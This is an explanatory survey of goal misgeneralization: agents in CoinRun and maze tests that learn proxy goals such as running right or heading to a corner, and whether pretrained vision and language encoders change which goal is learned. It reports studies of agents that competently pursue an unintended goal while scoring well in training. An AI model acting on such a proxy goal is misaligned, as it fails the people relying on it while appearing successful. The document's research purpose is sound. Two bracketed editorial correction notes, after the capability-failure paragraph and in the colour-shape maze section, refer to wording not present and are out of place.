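# Do pretrained vision and language models change which goal an agent learns? Results from CoinRun, maze and related tests

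## The question, the test environments and the kinds of pretrained model

CoinRun is a small platform video game that researchers use to study learning agents, which are programs that learn how to act from practice or examples instead of following hand-written rules. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right, beyond deadly saws, pits and pacing enemies. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the game. The agent gets a fixed reward for reaching the coin and no reward for anything else. Software builds each level from a random seed, so researchers can always test an agent on a new one.

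In the training version of one of these levels, the coin is always against the wall at the right-hand end. In the test version, the ground, saws and enemies are the same, but the coin is on a ledge halfway along. An agent that has learned to get the coin will go to the ledge, while one that has learned to run to the right-hand end will jump over the ledge and carry on to the wall, where there is nothing to collect. Nobody could tell these two agents apart on the training version, because there they make the same moves and earn the same reward.

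The training algorithm can't distinguish the two goals either. Suppose the reward *R* is given for touching the coin and the reward *R′* for reaching the right-hand end. The two are identical on every training level and differ only when the coin is moved, which is how *CoinRun* (2023) sets up the problem. An algorithm that adjusts an agent according to its score would make the same adjustments under either reward. More training levels of the same kind do not help, because the coin is at the right-hand end in those too. A reward like this is *confounded*, meaning that it is correct on every training example but fits more than one goal.

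Agents that learn CoinRun starting from random weights tend to end up running right. Designers build many newer agents on top of a network that has already learned from a large collection of photographs, captions or text, as *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes for general-purpose robots. Such a network may already have something like a concept of a coin. The open question is whether this changes which goal the agent learns.

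### What counts as goal misgeneralization

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The paper defines this as a failure in which an agent earns low reward in a new setting because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward from the one it was trained on. The *intended goal* is what the designers want, here the coin. The *proxy goal* is a different goal that earned the same reward in training.

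"Appearing to optimize" sounds vague, and Langosco and colleagues do try to pin it down. They compare two explanations of an agent's path τ through an environment. One treats the path as the work of a goal-seeker and averages over the goals it might have:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$$

Here η is the prior probability of each goal. The other explanation, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, treats the path as the output of a device, which is a fixed table of responses with no goal, and averages over devices in the same way. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if test reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average.

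They tested this on hand-built paths in a 20×20 grid. For a path leading straight to the place where the goal used to be, the negative log-probability was 14.1 under the goal-seeking explanation and 30 under the device explanation. Lower means more probable, so the path counts as goal-directed. For a path that mostly wandered at random after a change of starting point, the figures were 72 and 69, so the device explanation fit slightly better. Langosco and colleagues admit that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in practice people judge video-game agents by watching them and counting where they end up.

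The wandering path is an example of *capability failure*, in which the agent dies, gets stuck or drifts about without competently pursuing any goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, show both capability failure and goal misgeneralization in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its visual input upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent showed goal misgeneralization, because it still navigated the obstacles perfectly well but followed the bad partner from one penalty to the next.

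Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be *capable* of the intended goal in the new setting, a condition that will matter for pretrained models. They provisionally take this to mean that a little extra tuning would get the agent there much faster than learning from scratch. Suppose an agent can detect a coin only when it is beside a wall, and so runs past a coin on a ledge. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, that is goal misgeneralization. Under the stricter definition, the case looks borderline, because the agent may lack the means to do anything else.

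[Correction to the sentence just above, which came out garbled. It should read: "On the stricter definition it is a borderline case, because the agent may lack the means to do anything else." Also, the S2 marker in the fourth paragraph should wrap the title, *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), not the words after it.]

Goal misgeneralization also differs from a wrongly specified reward, where the designers reward the wrong thing and the agent misbehaves while scoring well. In goal misgeneralization the reward is correct (CoinRun never rewards an agent for reaching the wall), but the agent scores badly on it at test time.

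### The three test environments

All three tests adapt games from Procgen, a suite of 16 games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues built to study how agents cope with unfamiliar levels (*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). At each step, the agent receives a 64×64-pixel colour image and picks one of 15 actions, some of which do nothing in some games.

In the *displaced-coin test*, the agent trains on CoinRun levels where the coin is always at the right-hand end. Touching the coin gives a reward of 10. A level ends when the agent touches the coin, dies or runs out of time (after 1,000 steps in the original game). At test time, the coin is placed at random somewhere the agent can reach. The proxy goal is to reach the right-hand end. An agent heading there may touch the coin by accident, which is called an *incidental pickup*, so a raw count of coins collected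 overstates how many agents were pursuing the coin.

The *corner maze*, or Maze I, puts a mouse in a maze with one piece of cheese. Mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25 cells, and the mouse moves up, down, left or right. Procgen places the cheese at random. Langosco and colleagues fixed it in the top right corner for training and restored the random placement for the test, so that the test could distinguish an agent that goes to the cheese from one that goes to the top right corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined a network trained with the cheese anywhere in the top right 5×5 region, and *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) uses training regions of size 1 to 10.

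Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed the idea for this maze in 2020. In his sketch, a green arrow marks the exit of every training maze, and the test maze is larger, with the arrow somewhere other than the exit. The intended goal is the place (the exit) and the proxy is the object (the arrow). The cheese version reverses these roles, with the object as the intended goal and the place as the proxy. Because the training levels have the same structure in both versions, nothing in the data identifies which goal the designers intended.

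The *colour-shape maze*, or Maze II, removes position as a cue. The agent trains to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) gives the reward for reaching the line as 10 points and the time limit as 500 steps. The test replaces the yellow line with a red line and a yellow gem. By convention, the line is the intended goal and anything yellow is the proxy. This test is less clean than the other two because the original target is no longer there for the agent to ignore.

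[Correction: the phrase "in my-view-free terms" in the last sentence is a slip and should be deleted.]

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls levels on which the two goals require different behaviour *distinguishing* levels. It also suggests checking whether a proxy goal explains low reward by measuring how well the agent does on ordinary levels, and how much it would have earned on the distinguishing levels if the proxy goal had been rewarded. An agent that does badly on both has probably failed to learn either goal.

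### How the agents learn, and where pretraining comes in

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the weights of its network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Langosco and colleagues use a standard algorithm called PPO. A convolutional network processes the image and passes its output to both an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates the reward still to come. They train the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels.

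In imitation learning, the agent gets no rewards and instead learns from recordings to predict an expert's next action. In *Guide Your Agent with Adaptive Multimodal Rewards*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2023) train agents this way on all three tests. They point out that the recordings, like the reward, don't settle which goal the agent should learn. An expert heading for the coin and one heading for the wall produce the same recording. The experts are reinforcement learning agents from the training levels, so they may have learned to head for the wall themselves.

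Under either method, the network's *encoder* turns the image or text into a list of numbers, and its *policy* turns those numbers into an action. In an agent trained from scratch, both start with random weights and learn together from the task alone. Pretraining replaces the random encoder, or sometimes the whole network, with one already trained on other data, called the *pretrained backbone*.

Designers can leave the backbone *frozen*, with its weights unchanged, or *fine-tune* it by training it further on data from the task. A frozen encoder keeps whatever it learned about coins in pretraining, but it may work poorly on tiny cartoon images. Fine-tuning improves the fit, but the extra training data may contain the same coincidence that caused the trouble. *When Listening Becomes Easier* notes that robot policies can lose useful pretrained structure as they adapt.

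Backbones come in three broad families. *Image-only* models learn from pictures alone. An ImageNet classifier learns to assign photographs to categories using labels that people supplied. DINO, which Facebook researchers released in 2021, uses no labels and learns to give similar outputs for different crops of the same picture. Both may separate coins from saws, but they don't connect a coin with the word "coin".

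*Image-text* models learn to connect images with language. CLIP, from OpenAI, represents pictures and captions as lists of numbers, and its training makes those lists more similar for matching pairs and less similar for mismatched ones. M3AE learns by filling in hidden parts of images and text. Kim and colleagues use M3AE to encode the game image for the policy, and CLIP, in frozen and fine-tuned versions, to score how well the image matches an instruction such as "The goal is to collect the coin."

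*Language models* learn by predicting text. A language model can be a complete agent if its output names an action, or it can be part of a larger system. Vision-language-action models, the robot policies mentioned earlier, start from a model of images and text. That model either produces the robot's movements itself or passes its internal representations to a separate network, called an action expert, which produces the movements.

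### Two expectations

There are decent reasons to expect pretraining to favour the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learn proxies partly because proxies are easier to learn, using features that are simpler or that suit the network's *inductive biases*, its built-in leanings towards some solutions over others. A network trained from scratch has to learn to recognise the coin from a few pixels, and it gains nothing in training by doing so. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, suspect that their CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin. Their evidence is indirect. A helper system that read this internal state learned to step in near ledges, regardless of the coin. If they are right, a pretrained encoder could supply the missing representation, and the policy would only have to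 learn to approach the coin. Shah and colleagues also list pretraining among the techniques that often make models more robust, though they do not test whether it changes an agent's goal.

The opposing case starts from the tie. A new encoder does not add a single training level on which the coin and the right-hand end differ, so the reward leaves the choice exactly as open as before. *APT* (2026) works through a similar situation for robots that receive an image *v* and an instruction *ℓ* and must choose an action *a*. Suppose the image nearly gives the instruction away, so that the uncertainty left in *ℓ* once *v* is known, H(*ℓ*|*v*), is at most some small ε. Then

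$$0 \le H(a\mid v) - H(a\mid v,\ell) \le H(\ell\mid v) \le \varepsilon$$

A policy that ignores the instruction can get within ε of the best possible training loss. *APT* argues that training then drifts towards this simpler policy. The displaced-coin test is the extreme case, because the end of the level fully determines the coin's position during training, so a policy can ignore the coin without increasing its training loss.

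However, the inequality shows only that the shortcut loses little reward in training. Whether training prefers the shortcut depends on which policy is simpler *for the network being trained*, and pretraining might change that. It might not change it enough, because "go right" needs hardly any perception and no encoder makes it harder to learn.

An agent can also detect a target without going to it. Mini and colleagues found parts of a maze network trained from scratch that track the cheese, even though the agent sometimes heads for the corner instead. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) reports something similar in π0.5, a robot policy with a pretrained backbone. When the requested object moves, the model's attention follows it, but the arm still mostly reaches for the object's old place. This result counts against the idea that better concepts determine which goal an agent learns, although a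 robot arm that has learned many instructions is very different from a CoinRun agent.

*Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, a companion to Hubinger's maze proposal, suggests changing a model's inductive biases and seeing whether it learns different proxies. A direct experiment on pretrained models would swap the agent's encoder and keep everything else fixed. No published study appears to have done this on the three tests. The closest is a 2023 study by Kim and colleagues, which runs policies with pretrained encoders on all three but doesn't compare those policies with an otherwise identical agent whose encoder is trained from scratch.

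## Agents trained from scratch in CoinRun and the corner maze

Agents trained without pretraining, starting from random weights, are the baseline for judging whether pretraining changes an agent's goal. The main results for such agents in CoinRun and the corner maze date from 2022 and 2023, with additions from 2025 and 2026. The agents mostly run to the wall in CoinRun and head for the corner in the maze. How strongly they do so depends on small details of the training levels. In CoinRun, the most obvious score, the share of levels on which the agent gets the coin, is a poor measure of the agent's goal.

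### The original CoinRun agent

The network that Langosco and colleagues trained in 2022 is a stack of image filters with shortcut connections between the layers, adapted from the IMPALA design. They left out IMPALA's recurrent component, which would have given the agent a memory, and fed the network one frame at a time, so the agent cannot remember where a coin was after it scrolls off the screen. The maze version of the network has about 3.5 million parameters, far fewer than modern pretrained models have. One training run took roughly 30 hours on a single graphics card.

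After training, the agent reliably reached the end of ordinary levels, dodging saws and enemies. When the coin was not at the end, the agent generally ran past it and carried on to the end. Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour in runs with several different random seeds.

The researchers counted capability failures on the training levels. On the test levels, they counted goal misgeneralization, where the agent missed the coin but reached the end. Because the two rates come from different sets of levels, subtracting their sum from 100% does not give a success rate. For example, neither rate includes an agent that dies halfway through a test level.

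This sorting also requires an observer to tell incompetence from a wrong goal, which is sometimes hard. The 2023 paper *CoinRun* describes a level on which a standard agent stays on the left, apparently because monsters block the way to the wall. On the same level, a second agent that does pursue the coin jumps straight to it, which ends the level before the monsters arrive. An observer would score the first agent's behavior as a capability failure, although it plausibly got stuck because it was trying to reach the wall instead of the coin.

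### Why 59% is a bad score

The same paper shows most clearly that coin counts can mislead. In it, a standard agent trained with Langosco and colleagues' recipe got the coin on 59.13% of 50,000 test levels with displaced coins. That rate alone could suggest that the agent had learned to pursue the coin but sometimes failed to reach it.

They then scored a policy that had learned nothing and switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right. It picked up the coin incidentally on 55.50% of levels.

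| Agent | What it learned about the test levels | Levels on which it got the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Moves right at random | Nothing | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | Nothing | 59.13% |
| "Prudent" ACE agent | Images from 50 levels, without rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE agent | The same images, plus one human choice between two pictures | 71.70% |

The standard agent leads by 3.63 percentage points. With 50,000 levels per agent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.3 points, so the lead is real. But it could arise without the agent pursuing the coin, because the trained agent has learned to avoid lava and monsters, so it survives longer, travels further and passes more coins. The recorded play supports this reading. In one level, the agent jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin is in plain view behind it.

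The other two agents in the table use ACE, a proprietary method from the company Aligned AI. After normal training, the agent explores 50 test levels without reward, and the method compares images from these levels with images from training. It produces two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. The prudent agent maximises the average of the two. For the other agent, a person looks at one picture typical of each candidate and picks the coin. The agent then trains for another 100,000 steps on test levels, using its own estimate of the coin reward.

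These two agents are evidence that seeking the coin raises the score well above the right-moving baseline. The full ACE agent also turned back for the coin in the level where the standard agent kept jumping at the wall. Neither agent is directly comparable to the standard one, though, because both saw images from the test levels. *CoinRun* also gives no score for an agent trained on randomly placed coins, so it is hard to say whether 71.70% is close to the best this kind of network can achieve.

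The random right-mover also has a weakness as a baseline, because it is bad at the game. A skilled agent with no interest in coins should collect more of them by accident than an unskilled one, so the proper comparison is the same agent on the same levels with the coin hidden from it. Shah and colleagues ran that test in their 2022 replication of CoinRun. Making the coin invisible left the agent's reward nearly unchanged, which means the agent was collecting coins by accidentally running into them.

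The replication differs from the original in several ways that make the agreement more convincing. It used another learning algorithm, V-MPO, and a network with a memory, averaged results over ten random seeds, and tested each agent on 1,000 episodes. It also drew on nearly 100 million training levels, about a thousand times as many as Langosco and colleagues used. When the coin was always at the end of the level in training, the agents still did not learn to go for it.

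There is one small disagreement. Langosco and colleagues also calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it acted as though the coin were invisible, and their agent's rate of goal misgeneralization was somewhat lower than that, even with no displaced coins in training. Their agent may have been weakly attracted to the coin, or it may have died more often on the test levels, where a death does not count as goal misgeneralization. *CoinRun* notes that its scores look quite different from the original ones, and that one of the original authors confirmed the two papers had used different baselines. It is therefore unsafe to compare raw percentages between these papers, or to compare them with the coin rate of a pretrained agent reported without its own baseline.

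### The actor and the critic learn different proxies

"Run to the right-hand end" could mean moving right for as long as possible or finding the tall wall that always stood beside the coin. Langosco and colleagues separated the two and found both in the same agent.

They first examined the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward. They recorded its estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher near the end of a level than anywhere else, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. They also computed which pixels most affected the estimate, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. This method is rougher, and they say the coin may still have mattered a little.

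Langosco and colleagues next made the end wall permeable, so that the agent could walk through it. If the actor shared the critic's preference for the wall, the agent should have stopped there or come back. It reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time. In a typical episode, the critic's value estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin used to be. The actor had learned to move right rather than to seek the wall, to which the critic had learned to assign high value. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

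This matters for pretrained encoders because the actor and the critic use the same image features and have separate layers only at the top. One encoder therefore supported two different proxies at once, so the features alone cannot have determined which goal each part learned. The difference must have come from the layers above the encoder and from each part's training objective.

The encoder could still make a difference, since this one may have represented the coin too poorly for either part to use. But even with a better encoder, the layers on top would have to learn to use its features, and the training levels provide no incentive for that.

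### How much variation breaks the tie

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of levels sharply reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further.

That signal is weak. The standard agent above picked up about 59% of displaced coins by accident. If an agent that ignores the coin does the same, and 2% of training levels have displaced coins, it misses roughly 0.02 × 0.41, or less than 1%, of its possible reward. Yet this small difference was enough to affect what the agent learned. That may be partly because 2% of 100,000 levels is still 2,000 levels, and 200 million steps give the agent many chances to play them.

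Shah and colleagues instead moved the coin a short distance on most training levels, spreading coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level. The trained agent generalized to coins placed anywhere. So CoinRun agents can learn to generalize this way from a few large displacements or from many small ones.

The agents' reliance on location was harder to remove in the corner maze. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random inside a square region in the top right corner and gradually enlarged the region from 1 to 16 cells on a side. Performance on fully random mazes improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because once the region covers more than one cell, going to the exact corner no longer guarantees the reward.

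The shape of the levels may explain the difference. A CoinRun agent that runs right will pass close to nearly every coin, so it could learn to run right and grab any coin that is near. An agent with this mixed habit would score almost perfectly on the displaced-coin test. The same habit fails in a maze when the cheese is down a branch that the agent never enters on its way to the corner. In training, the habit barely reduces the agent's reward, because the cheese is always near the corner and the reward shrinks by only 0.1% per step. A 20-step detour reduces it by about 2%.

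There is good evidence of a habit like this in the maze, discussed below, but for CoinRun it is a guess. If the guess is right, even the CoinRun agents that "generalized correctly" may have kept the proxy and learned to pursue the coin as well.

### Why rare levels can fail to teach the goal

The 2025 paper *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves a formal version of this. Suppose a share α of the training levels are distinguishing levels, which separate the two goals. On all other levels, any policy that is ideal for the proxy is also ideal for the intended goal. The total reward on each level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and *V*(π) is the average intended reward that a policy π earns in training.

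Now compare the best possible policy, π\*, with a policy π′ that pursues the proxy everywhere. On the ordinary levels the two earn the same. On the distinguishing levels π′ might earn nothing at all, while π\* earns at most 1. Since those levels make up only a share α of the total,

$$V(\pi') \;\ge\; V(\pi^*) - \alpha$$

Training never finds the exact optimum, so suppose it stops at some policy within ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, the proxy-seeking policy π′ is close enough to count as a success, and the training objective doesn't rule it out. If a share β of the levels in deployment are distinguishing, and ignoring the intended goal lowers the return by more than *C* on each of them, then π′ falls short of the best policy by more than β*C*.

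In the standard displaced-coin test and the 1×1 corner maze, α is exactly zero. The argument therefore holds even when ε = 0, so even flawless training would not determine which goal the agent learns. The theorem is explicitly limited to what is possible and leaves out inductive bias, so it does not predict which policy training will find. Any effect of a pretrained encoder would have to come through that inductive bias.

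The experiments used a maze in which the cheese is usually in the top *left* corner. They varied α, the share of distinguishing levels, from zero to 10%, and included an agent trained only on distinguishing levels for comparison. Ordinary training, which draws fresh levels at random from a fixed mix, kept producing corner-seeking agents until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In a second maze, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, about 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. The paper also notes that Langosco and colleagues never tried a smaller share in CoinRun, so their experiment doesn't show where the threshold lies.

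The agent in this maze receives three grids of zeros and ones, which mark the walls, the mouse and the cheese. Agents still learned to go to the corner, even though they didn't have to decode colours or textures to locate the cheese. Poor perception therefore cannot explain why they learned the proxy in this maze, which is evidence against the idea that a better encoder would fix the problem by itself. However, the maze is simplified, and perception could matter more in CoinRun, where the agent has to find the coin among the pixels.

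The remedy that the paper proposes is to change which levels the agent practises on. *Regret* is the gap between the reward a policy earns on a level and the most that any policy could earn there:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

where θ stands for the level. An agent that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a lot when it is elsewhere. If an adversary keeps choosing the levels with the highest regret, it will keep choosing levels with displaced cheese, and the agent will get plenty of practice on exactly the cases that ordinary training rarely shows it. The second theorem in the paper proves that a policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible reward in deployment, whatever the mix of levels there.

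In practice, the adversary is imperfect. In the cheese maze, all the regret-based methods avoided goal misgeneralization when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some still did so at lower shares. A method that only replays levels it has already sampled cannot help when none of them are distinguishing. One method that edits levels succeeded starting with no distinguishing levels, but only when its edits could move the cheese, which amounts to adding the missing levels. All these methods also need the reward to be correct on the distinguishing levels, so they make good use of evidence about the intended goal but cannot replace it.

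The paper's separate scoring of intended and proxy reward is easier to apply to pretrained agents. On distinguishing levels, the agents from ordinary training earned little intended reward and a lot of proxy reward. They also did well on ordinary levels, and this combination is what goal misgeneralization should produce. The CoinRun results above would be much easier to interpret if every coin rate were reported alongside the share of levels on which the agent reached the wall instead.

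### One network, several goals

In 2023, Mini and colleagues focused on one of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks, the one trained on the 5×5 cheese region. It went to the cheese in some mazes and towards the corner in others, and in a few it reached neither. They found that it is too simple to treat the goal, as this report has so far, as a single thing that an agent either has or lacks.

The researchers wanted to know whether the mouse chose randomly between the cheese and the corner. For each maze, they found the *decision square*, where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. From 10,000 random mazes, they removed those without a decision square and those with the cheese inside the training region, which left 5,239. This is a cleaner test than CoinRun's because, past the decision square, the mouse can't run into the cheese on its way to the corner.

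The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. Mini and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, with three distances as inputs. If *p* is the probability that the mouse reaches the cheese,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b_0-b_1\,d_{\text{corner}}-b_2\,s_{\text{fork}}-b_3\,d_{\text{fork}}$$

Here *d*<sub>corner</sub> is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner, *s*<sub>fork</sub> is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and *d*<sub>fork</sub> is the straight-line distance between those two points. The fitted values of *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃ were all positive, so a greater distance of any kind made the mouse less likely to go for the cheese. The formula predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes, while always guessing "cheese" would have been correct in 71.4%. The formula leaves a fair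 amount unexplained, but the choice clearly depends on the layout.

The last term, straight-line distance, is odd because a mouse cannot walk through walls, so a sensible strategy for reaching the cheese would consider only the number of steps. This mouse apparently responded to both. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing the cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it. This is the evidence for the mixed habit suggested earlier, in which the mouse heads for the usual place but goes for the cheese if it looks close.

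They also found 11 channels out of 128, about halfway through the network, whose activity marks the cheese's position. To check that these channels affect behaviour, they replaced the channels' activity with activity recorded in other mazes. This changed the mouse's preferred move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. They could also steer the mouse by raising a single number in one channel, out of 32,768 numbers at that layer, which often sent the mouse to the matching spot in the maze.

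Steering worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. Moving the real cheese also worked better than editing the channels, so the network must track the cheese in other ways too. When Mini and colleagues measured the effect over all positions in a maze instead of only at decision squares, it was weaker than they had expected. Still, the network had learned to act on the cheese's position as well as to detect it.

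What the agent learned depended on the training region. The networks trained with regions of 1×1 and 2×2 cells did not pursue cheese outside the top right 5×5 area, whereas those trained with larger regions showed broadly the same pattern of distances as the main network. It is therefore risky to treat any one of these results as the from-scratch baseline for the corner maze. If a pretrained agent reached the cheese in 70% of test mazes, that would be remarkable if the cheese had always been in the corner cell during training, but not if the training region had been 5×5, because a network with no pretraining can then do about as well.

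*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) suggests that mixtures of this kind are common and that the order of training affects them. Brown and Young trained convolutional agents from scratch to reach particular objects in 8×8 mazes. Some agents trained on one object, and others on a first object and then a second. The researchers then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, often ones it had never seen in training, and recorded which it reached first.

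The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating, and the scores predicted which object an agent chose more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted through the second, even when the second object was unrelated to them.

That last result is the closest this line of work comes to pretraining. If earlier training can affect which goal an agent later pursues, an encoder's pretraining might do so too. But in these experiments, the earlier training already rewarded the agent for reaching something. Learning to label photographs or match captions to images doesn't involve reaching anything, so it may improve only the agent's perception.

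## Colour or shape: how arbitrary the learned goal can be

In CoinRun and the corner maze, an agent can learn where to go without looking at the target. In the colour-shape maze, it has to find the yellow line by its appearance, and it could learn to look for either yellow things or lines. A different encoder should therefore be most likely to change an agent's goal in this maze.

Langosco and colleagues gave their trained agent a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it went for the gem 89% of the time. That figure is based on 102 runs, with a margin of error of about six percentage points, and excludes runs in which the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Later experiments suggest that colour only partly explains how these networks generalize, and that training the same network again can change the result.

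### What the agent could see

Ramanauskas and Şimşek set out to reproduce this result in 2023 and found problems with the images. The game draws each maze at 512×512 pixels and shrinks it to 64×64 for the agent, which leaves two or three pixels per cell in the largest mazes. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. So on many test levels, the agent couldn't have chosen the red line, whatever its goal. The two yellows were also slightly different shades, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

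This makes the 89% much weaker evidence for a preference. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler maze that is always 5×5 cells and has no dead ends, with objects in pure colours that survive the shrinking. Touching either object ends the episode. A training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics card instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them on over 10 million episodes.

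The experiments measured preference and capability separately. Preference is the share of test episodes in which the agent reaches one object before the other. Capability is the average number of steps it takes to reach either, which was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random. Without the step count, an agent moving at random could be mistaken for a capable one with no preference between the objects.

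They also corrected for agents picking up objects by accident. When they made one object invisible, an agent heading for the yellow line still stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time, so a score of 80% in this maze already indicates a full preference.

### The goal was often a colour channel

In the main experiment, 100 agents were trained to reach a yellow line, differing only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, most strongly preferred the gem, as in the original result. Several had no preference but navigated just as well.

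Ramanauskas and Şimşek then tested the same agents with a green line instead of the red one. Many now preferred the line to the yellow gem, while others still chose the gem. This is odd if the agents were looking for yellow, since neither line is yellow.

The explanation is that the network receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, so a yellow line on a black background looks the same in the red and green grids, and an agent can find it using either.

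To an agent that uses the green grid, a green line looks exactly like the training target, while a yellow gem has the right brightness but the wrong shape. The agent therefore chooses the line over the gem. A red line doesn't appear in the green grid, so the same agent chooses a yellow gem over a red line. A researcher who ran only the first test would conclude that the agent had learned shape, and one who ran only the second would conclude that it had learned colour.

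To test this explanation, 100 new agents were trained on black backgrounds and offered a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly between the two, and many showed no strong preference. Agents that preferred the green line also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as expected if this explanation is correct. Differences in one preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the other.

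That explanation fits the results well but not completely, and one result is hard to reconcile with it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on a red line against a black background, where the target appears in only one colour channel, so the agents had no choice of channel. They expected no goal misgeneralization. But when they offered these agents a yellow line and a red gem, the agents again split about evenly, and the paper does not explain why. Perhaps some agents avoided the yellow line because it contains green, which the training target did not. Agents with this training seemed to steer away from green and blue lines in other tests, possibly because the network responds to them as it does to walls, but nobody has tested this.

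A pretrained encoder would probably weaken this quirk, because a network trained on photographs combines the three colour channels early on and is unlikely to pass a pure green signal to the policy. We can't infer from this which goal the agent would learn instead.

### How much depends on the seed

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, again varying only the seed. A white line appears in all three colour channels, which gives the agent more ways to find it. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects and searched the results for outliers. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were red, green or blue, and strongly preferred purple lines.

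The figure of about 1 in 500 is very rough, because one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 90. The researchers also searched 22 measurements per agent for anything unusual, so they were likely to find some agent that was unique in some way. The ordinary variation between agents is more worrying. After identical training, roughly half of the agents pursue one object and half pursue the other, so we can learn little about the training method from a single agent.

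Starting every agent from the same pretrained network might reduce this variation, but evidence from language models suggests that a lot can remain. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early pretrained language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of a small added layer and in the order of the training examples. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On sentences that swapped subject and object, where the model had to recognise that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%. This evidence is indirect, because BERT was classifying sentences rather than pursuing goals.

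This makes small comparisons between encoders risky. Suppose half of all training runs produce a colour-seeking agent and half a shape-seeking one, whichever encoder they use. If researchers train three agents with each of two encoders, the number of shape-seekers will differ by two or more about 22% of the time. Getting three shape-seekers with one encoder and one with the other would look like an effect of the encoder, but it could easily be luck.

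### Mazes in which shape wins

In the mazes of Brown and Young (2026), by contrast, shape usually outweighed colour. Their targets combined one of three colours with one of four shapes, giving 12 possible goals. They trained one agent on each goal, then trained eight copies of each agent, each on a different second goal, for a total of 108 agents. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. The tests added a new colour and two new shapes, giving 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with each pair.

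The agents' preference scores predicted choices on held-out pairs with 89.73% accuracy. This is an average over a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a distracting object in the maze, and it excludes pairs where the agent was close to indifferent. Because the scores were tested on new pairs for agents whose other choices were already known, the result shows that each agent's choices are consistent with one another. It does not show that the scores can predict what a newly trained agent will prefer.

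Shape had more influence than colour on average, but not for every agent. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while the one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and was influenced only slightly by diamonds. Crosses had the strongest influence of any feature, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest.

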